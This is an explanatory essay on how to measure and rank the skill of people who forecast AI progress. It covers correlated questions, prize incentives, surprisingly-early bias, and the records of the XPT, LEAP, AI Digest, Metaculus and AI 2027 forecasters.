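Here t is the time left until the question resolves. An average forecaster's expected accuracy is b₀ long before resolution and b₁ at the end, and b₂ sets how quickly accuracy moves from b₀ to b₁. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how well the question separates skilled from unskilled forecasters. Someone who joins in the last week gets little credit for being accurate, because the model predicts that everyone will be accurate by then.

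This model was combined with test results, activity and demographic information to predict accuracy on later questions. After 80 questions had resolved in the first season, it explained 57% of the variation in skill between people. A simpler model that also adjusted for time and difficulty explained 41%, and standardized averages explained 34%. In the second season, after 200 questions, the figures were closer, at 53%, 48% and 41%.

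The detailed model needs a lot of data. In the Good Judgment data, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that its skill estimates correlated at only 0.22 with standardized accuracy on other questions. They suggest using such models where most people answer most questions, and simpler standardized scores on open sites. The model also gives each person a single skill level, so it can't show that someone forecasts computer chips very well and elections poorly.

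### Forty questions on Metaculus

When Metaculus designed its Peer Accuracy ranking, it first ranked people by their average peer score, and the leaders were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, but nearly all the new leaders had answered between 30 and 40. Wherever Metaculus moved the threshold, people just above it took the top places, and anyone one question short was excluded from the ranking.

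It solved this by adding imaginary questions, each scored 0, until each person had 40 questions. A forecaster who averages +60 on four questions then gets 240 / 40 = +6, while one who averages +15 on 40 questions keeps the +15.

To see why the leaders kept gathering at the threshold, suppose nobody has any skill, and luck gives each person's peer score on a question a standard deviation of 40 points. The table shows the best average to expect among 500 such people, by number of questions answered.

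| Questions answered | Plain average | Zeros added up to 40 questions | 40 zeros added for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +61 | +6 | +6 |
| 30 | +22 | +17 | +10 |
| 40 | +19 | +19 | +10 |
| 200 | +9 | +9 | +7 |

Under the plain average, the luckiest people with four questions easily beat a skilled forecaster who averages +20 over 200 questions. The 40-question rule removes them, but among those who remain, luck helps people with exactly 40 questions most, and the luckiest of them almost matches the skilled forecaster. Adding 40 zeros to everyone's record before averaging would widen the gap, with the skilled forecaster at +17 and the luckiest unskilled one at +10. However, a good forecaster's score would then keep rising with the number of questions answered, even if their accuracy stayed the same.

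Metaculus also considered medals for three- and six-month periods, but rejected them because there were too few questions and luck had too much influence. Its current ranking applies the same idea by requiring at least 30 questions' worth of coverage.

### Why 40 AI questions may be worth five

All these numbers are based on the assumption that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. Suppose a platform opens 40 questions in January about which benchmarks AI will pass and which tasks it will complete by December. In June a company releases an unexpectedly strong model, and 15 of the questions resolve Yes within weeks. An optimist gets 15 excellent scores, but they all come from being right about one release.

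The size of the effect depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores on any two questions. If each score has a variance of σ², the average of n scores has a variance of (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m independent scores would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that the n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is 40 / 8.8, or about 4.5.

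| Number of questions | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

However many questions a platform adds, together they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent questions. At a correlation of 0.2 between questions, going from 40 questions to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about half an independent question. With the Good Judgment Project's value of k, 40 independent questions would give a correlation of about 0.84 between two records. If the 40 questions are equivalent to only 4.5 independent ones, as they are at ρ = 0.2, the correlation between records falls to about 0.38.

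The figure of 0.2 is an illustration, and the real correlation will vary between sets of questions. It is probably high when the questions all depend on the general pace of AI progress, and lower when they cover a mix of benchmarks, court cases, company finances and legislation. Organizers therefore learn more from adding questions on a new subject than from adding more on the same one.

Large benchmarks can also have far fewer independent tests than forecasts. For example, each *ForecastBench* question drawn from a dataset requires eight forecasts that differ only in their resolution date, and half of the 1,000 questions in a round combine two other questions from the same set.

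Metaculus reduces this problem by giving lower weights to highly correlated tournament questions. If three questions ask whether AI will reach a milestone by 2027, 2030 and 2040, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, they count as 3 / 2.6 = 1.15 questions under the formula. Giving each a weight of about 0.38 would stop one event from counting three times. The weights should be set before anyone knows the answers, as with a time average. Reduced weights help least when the connection isn't obvious in advance. For example, one new model might settle questions about coding, mathematics and company revenue together.

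### What prizes do to small contests

Prizes for the top places reward distorted forecasts most when contestants are ranked on only a few questions. If the most likely outcome happens, many others will have predicted it too, so a contestant who needs to finish first may do better by overstating the chance of an unlikely one.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions and 30 other players. One player knew the true probability of every possible answer. When that player reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a player picked at random. Distorting one of the five forecasts raised the chance to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%.

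In a simulated contest with ten yes-or-no questions, the players who did best were skilled forecasters who randomly changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100%. Skilled forecasters who reported their true beliefs reached the top five less often than unskilled ones, whose larger errors sometimes happened to push their forecasts toward the actual outcome.

The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once a contest had about ten questions. But if 40 AI questions are equivalent to only 4.5 independent ones, a contest with 40 of them may behave like the five-question simulation. A contestant could raise every forecast about AI progress and hope for a strong release, effectively making one large gamble. Metaculus' rule of sharing prize money by squared peer scores also relies on having many independent questions, so the same concern applies.

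Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that a higher expected score always means a higher chance of winning. Peer scores suit this well because they add up to zero across forecasters, which keeps the total number of tickets fixed. Suppose 30 people forecast on 40 questions. The worst possible peer score on a question is −691, so each person could start with 27,640 tickets and gain or lose one for every point of their total score. Each person's chance of winning would then rise linearly with their score, which makes honest forecasting the best strategy.

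The disadvantage is that skill would hardly matter. Someone who averaged +20 on all 40 questions would have a 3.43% chance of winning, compared with 3.33% for an average contestant. Sempere and Lawsen recognize that payouts that are too flat give people little reason to work hard, while payouts that are too steep bring back the incentive to gamble.

Reputation can also act as a prize. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of its public site, so someone who wants the title may care more about reaching the top 2% than about being as accurate as possible. People can also enter many contests and publicize only their good results. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, though organizers might then have to offer more money.

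Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. The first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which had a $50,000 prize fund, attracted few forecasts. The organizers then required at least three comments from each participant, but anyone who explained a good forecast still helped rivals copy it. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with money at stake. Rewarding a group for its joint accuracy would give its members a reason to share information, but it would also make it harder to tell which of them were skilled.

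## Do good records identify the people who forecast AI progress well?

People who forecast one set of geopolitical questions accurately tend to do well on the next. The best-known attempt to learn something similar about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, ranging from benchmark scores a few years ahead to the risk of human extinction, and the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 today, so the organizers wanted to know whether the people who were right about the near future leaned a particular way on distant risks.

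### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and measures accuracy in standard deviations from the median participant. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles and could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

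The two groups were much further apart on AI. Three of the questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

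| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios together makes the outcomes 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favor if the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they amount to one or two independent tests.

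The overall scores were level because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, but only AI changed a great deal. More AI benchmarks in the tournament would therefore have ranked the experts first, and more climate questions would have ranked them second.

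Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The researchers attribute this partly to the number of questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, which didn't happen. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even the median showed only weak signs of beating the no-change algorithm, and no sign of beating the trend algorithm.

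### How the Olympiad question entered the record

The institute describes the 38 as near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, which leaves open whether it chose them by their planned deadlines. If it instead included every question that had resolved by then, the set would have surprisingly-early bias.

At least one question has this problem. Participants forecast the year AI would win Olympiad gold, and the question resolved because AI won it in 2025. If AI had failed that year, the question would still be open, and experts who had expected an early win would not yet have been penalized.

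Leaving out the Olympiad question changes little, since the experts average 30.0% on the other three questions and the superforecasters 12.2%. Those three are safer because a benchmark has a best score on any given date, whether progress has been fast or slow. A fair record would also count date questions that are still pending, such as when the first advanced AI will appear, and penalize people for the probability they put on years that have passed without the event. The penalties would probably be small. Under the log score, the Olympiad result put the experts 1.32 ahead. If they had given 10% to dates that passed without an event, and superforecasters had given nothing, the experts would lose 0.11 per question. About a dozen such questions would cancel their Olympiad gain.

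### Accuracy and views about long-run risk

The participants disagreed sharply about long-term dangers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of paid argument hardly moved either side. If short-run accuracy had been clearly linked to one of these positions, outsiders would have had a reason to prefer that position.

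The researchers found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the estimates. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, researchers can't tell a correlation from zero unless it reaches about 0.15. Luck in the short-run scores also makes any real correlation look smaller. If two such sets of scores for the same people correlated at 0.4, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would show up as only about 0.13, and researchers would probably miss it in the XPT data.

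The accuracy score also combines AI questions with questions on other topics. AI specialists were both more accurate about AI and more worried about it, so forecasters who did better on the AI questions alone might also give higher estimates of AI risk. But four closely connected outcomes are weak evidence for judging forecasts about 2100.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this 9% and superforecasters 1%. A No would separate the groups by less than 0.01 on the Brier scale, so it would provide little evidence about who forecasts AI better. A Yes would put the experts 0.15 ahead.

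### What the LEAP panel has got wrong so far

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its monthly LEAP panel for more forecasts with near deadlines. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

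The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. As a reader pointed out under the institute's post, the hard set contained 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three of them. The four leading models had previously solved one each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new. A single problem moves the score by nearly seven points, so part of any forecaster's success or failure on this question is luck.

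The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that included forecasts of the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of the software tasks, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

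The same survey found that superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Their median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the summer of 2025, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which they were the most optimistic group about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, with a date of 2028. Even that date may be too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled humans on the ForecastBench benchmark.

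These results compare the median forecasts of whole groups, but a reader choosing an AI forecaster needs individual results more. The institute has said it looks forward to identifying the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the LiveCodeBench one, to see what they believe about other subjects.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what these leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

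| Forecast | Predicted | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 (the *AI 2027* scenario) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
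| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies by end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | pending, possibly too high |

Almost everyone missed the advances in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the advances, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

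Todd's comparison is useful because it covers the same period for several groups, but it doesn't rank them by a proper scoring rule. Todd chose the questions, graded some of his own answers and mostly compared single numbers with outcomes. Probabilities for the whole range of outcomes would show whether a forecaster thought a score of 94% on FrontierMath was unlikely or impossible.

Checking in October can also show that a December forecast was too low but not that it was too high, because the best score on a benchmark can only rise. *AI progress* questions about the longest task or the best score therefore suffer from surprisingly-early bias, even though they ask for a number and not for a Yes or No. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath miss, because the best score will not fall from 94% back to 32%. But the conclusion that "almost everyone underestimated" applies only to forecasts that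 have already failed, and some of the others are still undecided.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same limitation, although its design tests more fairly whether a forecaster expects too much or too little. Its author gave AI about an 80% chance of doing five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing five harder ones, in areas such as game play, video and mathematics. The author reviewed the forecasts on 13 August, however, when a task could already count as a success but not yet as a failure.

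### A survey whose deadline has passed

AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 avoids this problem because all its questions closed at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes answers from 421 people, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. These respondents already tended to expect fast AI progress. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

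| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
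| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

People overestimated the public's concern about AI and progress on software faults, but they underestimated hacking and underestimated revenue by almost half. Eight months later, most LEAP panelists were more cautious about FrontierMath than this group had been. Todd's 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most panelists' forecasts but lower than the AI Digest median for the end of 2025.

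The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecasts for three of them were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April, so that question had no valid answer.

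About a third of the forecasters chose to add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The average over the seven questions in the table was 77%, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. The ranges were about right on the benchmarks but much too narrow on revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold in a year when many people had assumed two- or threefold growth.

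People who expected fast long-run progress didn't do better on these questions. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but their mean forecasting score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the rest, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people with long timelines don't necessarily forecast low benchmark scores. Someone may expect scores to rise sharply but doubt that high scores mean much outside the test. A good record on benchmarks therefore won't show whose view of the 2030s is right when two people disagree on that point.

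Forecasters' accuracy depended heavily on when they answered. FrontierMath scores stood at 2% until OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The median forecast was around 30 points too low before that announcement and around 10 points too high after it. On that question, answering a few weeks later probably improved accuracy more than any difference in judgement between forecasters did.

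### Which group leads has changed before

Specialists did better than superforecasters on AI in the XPT, but an earlier exercise had the opposite result. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and he repeated the exercise for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters underestimated progress both times, and experts underestimated it even more.

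Researchers' long-range forecasts haven't always underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review, concluded that their forecasts had on the whole been "just right". That would have seemed a good reason in 2023 to trust the next survey of AI researchers, but a survey of this kind gave 2054 as the date when AI would solve an open mathematics problem.

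*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the wider literature, found it unclear whether skilled generalists beat specialists in the specialists' own field, mainly because there is little data. On AI questions, generalists did better in Steinhardt's contests and specialists did better in the XPT. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, generalists again expected faster progress than specialists did, but most of those questions haven't resolved. A label such as "expert" or "superforecaster" is a poor substitute for an individual's record.

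### Metaculus's early record on AI

Metaculus has the longest public record on AI questions, and people have argued about how good it is. By early 2023, its community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.198 at resolution on 46 yes-or-no questions about AI, compared with 0.092 on all questions. The AI score was 0.240 six months before resolution. A year before resolution it was 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

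Such figures led to a claim that the site's AI forecasts were close to chance. Metaculus replied that this was true only of a small subset of its questions, and that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, especially on questions with numerical answers. It also objected to treating a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to tossing a coin. That objection is sound, because someone who knows that an event has a 29% chance can expect a score of 0.206 on it. A score of 0.207 could therefore come from poor forecasts or from good forecasts on uncertain questions.

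The apparent decline in accuracy further from resolution is even harder to interpret. The figure for a year before resolution covers 13 questions and the one for six months covers 21, so they differ in the questions included as well as in distance. Both distances are also counted back from the resolution date, which on a by-date question depends on whether the event happened. The analysis can't show how accurate the site was a year after a question opened, or a year before its deadline.

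Besides the community median, Metaculus used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better past scores and then adjusted the result for known biases. On the 46 AI questions, it scored 0.128 against the community's 0.198 (lower is better), a much larger improvement than on all questions, where it scored 0.087 against 0.092. This hints that past accuracy carries over to AI, but the evidence is weak because the adjustment may have produced much of the gain, 46 connected questions are a small sample, and the good past scores came largely from other subjects.

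### Outlook and skill look alike in a fast year

When nearly everyone expects slower progress than occurs, the people who expected the most progress score best, whether they understood something or are just inclined to expect a lot. This can completely hide skill, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 benchmarks each have a trend that anyone can extend to the end of the year. Eva starts from the trends and knows the benchmarks well, so her forecasts scatter around the truth by about 5 points when progress continues on trend. Karl adds 15 points to every trend out of general enthusiasm, and his forecasts scatter by 10 points. The table gives each forecaster's typical miss, the square root of the average squared error.

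| What happens to scores that year | Eva | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points above trend | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| On trend | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 10 points below trend | 11.2 | 26.9 |

In the fast year Karl clearly beats Eva, although he knows half as much about the individual benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't change this. A forecaster's average squared error is the square of their average miss plus the variance of their misses around that average. Twenty benchmarks give twenty readings of how widely the misses scatter, which is 5 for Eva and 10 for Karl in every kind of year, but only one reading of whether the forecaster had the general pace right, because a single pace drives all the benchmarks.

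We can measure the scatter separately by subtracting each person's average miss before comparing people. The AI Digest medians for the four percentage benchmarks missed by +7, −20, −13 and −1 points. They were 7 points too low on average, and the misses varied around that average by about 10 points. In 2025, then, knowing which benchmarks would move mattered at least as much as having the right general outlook.

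But a ranking by scatter alone leaves out how well people forecast the overall pace of AI, which planners care about more than whether hacking scores will rise faster than office-task scores. Karl may also have had good reasons for his 15 points, such as knowing how much computing power companies were about to use. One year of forecasts isn't enough to tell whether he had such reasons or was just enthusiastic.

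A second fast year would not distinguish a forecaster with insight from one who, like Karl, always adds 15 points. If progress runs above trend for three years in a row, someone with that habit will do well in all three, and the correlation between their yearly scores will look like lasting skill. Evidence that a forecaster understands the pace of progress has to come from a period when the pace changes, or from questions on which progress disappointed. In those cases, someone with insight would lower the forecast in time, while Karl would keep adding 15 points.

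### Do the same people stay accurate?

No published study appears to follow individual forecasters from one set of AI questions to a later one and report whether the best stayed ahead. None appears to compare the same people's results on AI questions where progress was faster than expected with their results where it was slower. The correlations between records in Himmelstein and colleagues and the Good Judgment research all come from geopolitical tournaments.

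A few individual cases are relevant to this question. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up research less than the scenario assumed. Revenue was the exception, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

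In 2025 these forecasters had leaned too far towards fast progress on most measures, and they lengthened their timelines in response. By October 2026 Todd put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That verdict is partly relative to other people's much slower forecasts, since progress was still behind the scenario. The scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that their overall forecast was too fast.

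Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, also published an essay in 2021 describing the world up to 2026, and later evaluated it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Two forecasts by one person, less than four years apart, could show lasting skill, but both expected fast progress in a period when progress was fast, and Kokotajlo graded the first one himself. His record would be stronger evidence if other people had scored both forecasts on questions set in advance, including some on which AI fell short.

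Todd's account suggests that good AI forecasters differ from bad ones partly in method, which people can learn. One mistake was placing forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when progress stayed on the faster one. Another was misreading the early part of a benchmark's curve. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can come shortly before a rapid climb. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports that his forecasts have improved since. Anyone who made the same corrections would improve even without a good earlier record, so a record from early 2025 would undervalue them.

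LEAP is the best placed to test whether forecasters' accuracy carries over from one year to the next, because it surveys largely the same people every month. 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the eighth. Its organizers could rank panelists by accuracy on the questions about 2025 and check whether the ranking predicts accuracy on the questions about 2026. AI Digest could do the same with people who take both its 2025 and 2026 surveys, once the second has closed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third of 421 in the 2025 survey, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. These two results fit the idea that skill carries over, but nobody has reported how the other well-known forecasters placed.

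Such tests can separate skill from outlook only if their questions include areas where optimists were wrong. Between about 2017 and 2022, for example, companies repeatedly promised fully autonomous cars within a few years, and several later gave up. A person who expected fast progress everywhere would have been badly wrong about driverless cars then and right about mathematics in 2026.

### Underestimated progress and inflated forecasts

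The underestimates of AI progress are compatible with Hoga and Lehmann's finding that people on Metaculus give unscheduled events too high a probability, mainly because the two findings concern different questions.

Most of the evidence on AI comes from questions about a quantity on a set date, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. These questions can't resolve early, so impatient forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. Hoga and Lehmann studied yes-or-no questions, hardly any of them about AI, and the inflation they found disappears at probabilities around 7%. Forecasts of famous AI surprises, such as 2.3% for the Olympiad gold and 7% for a Millennium Prize problem, were at or below that level.

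A forecast can also be higher than the forecaster's own belief and still too low. Suppose someone believes that a breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening by the deadline and values points for an early Yes 1.6 times as much as points for a No. Their best report is 29%. If the true chance is 60%, that report is far too low, though closer to the truth than their actual belief.

The XPT fits this account, since its participants expected too much of climate technology and too little of AI. A larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found something comparable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study analyzed about a million resolved questions from four platforms, and that group forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.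 Forecasters can tend to expect events too soon and still expect them too late in one subject.

A real conflict would arise if people gave AI breakthroughs probabilities that were too low across a complete set of by-date questions whose deadlines had all passed. The three OpenAI risk ratings that rose in 2025 suggest this pattern, since forecasts averaged 52% and all three events happened, but one company's decisions determined all three outcomes. The Olympiad gold and the Navier–Stokes proof also suggest it, but people discuss them because they happened. Questions about AI milestones that people expected by now but that haven't arrived have received much less attention.
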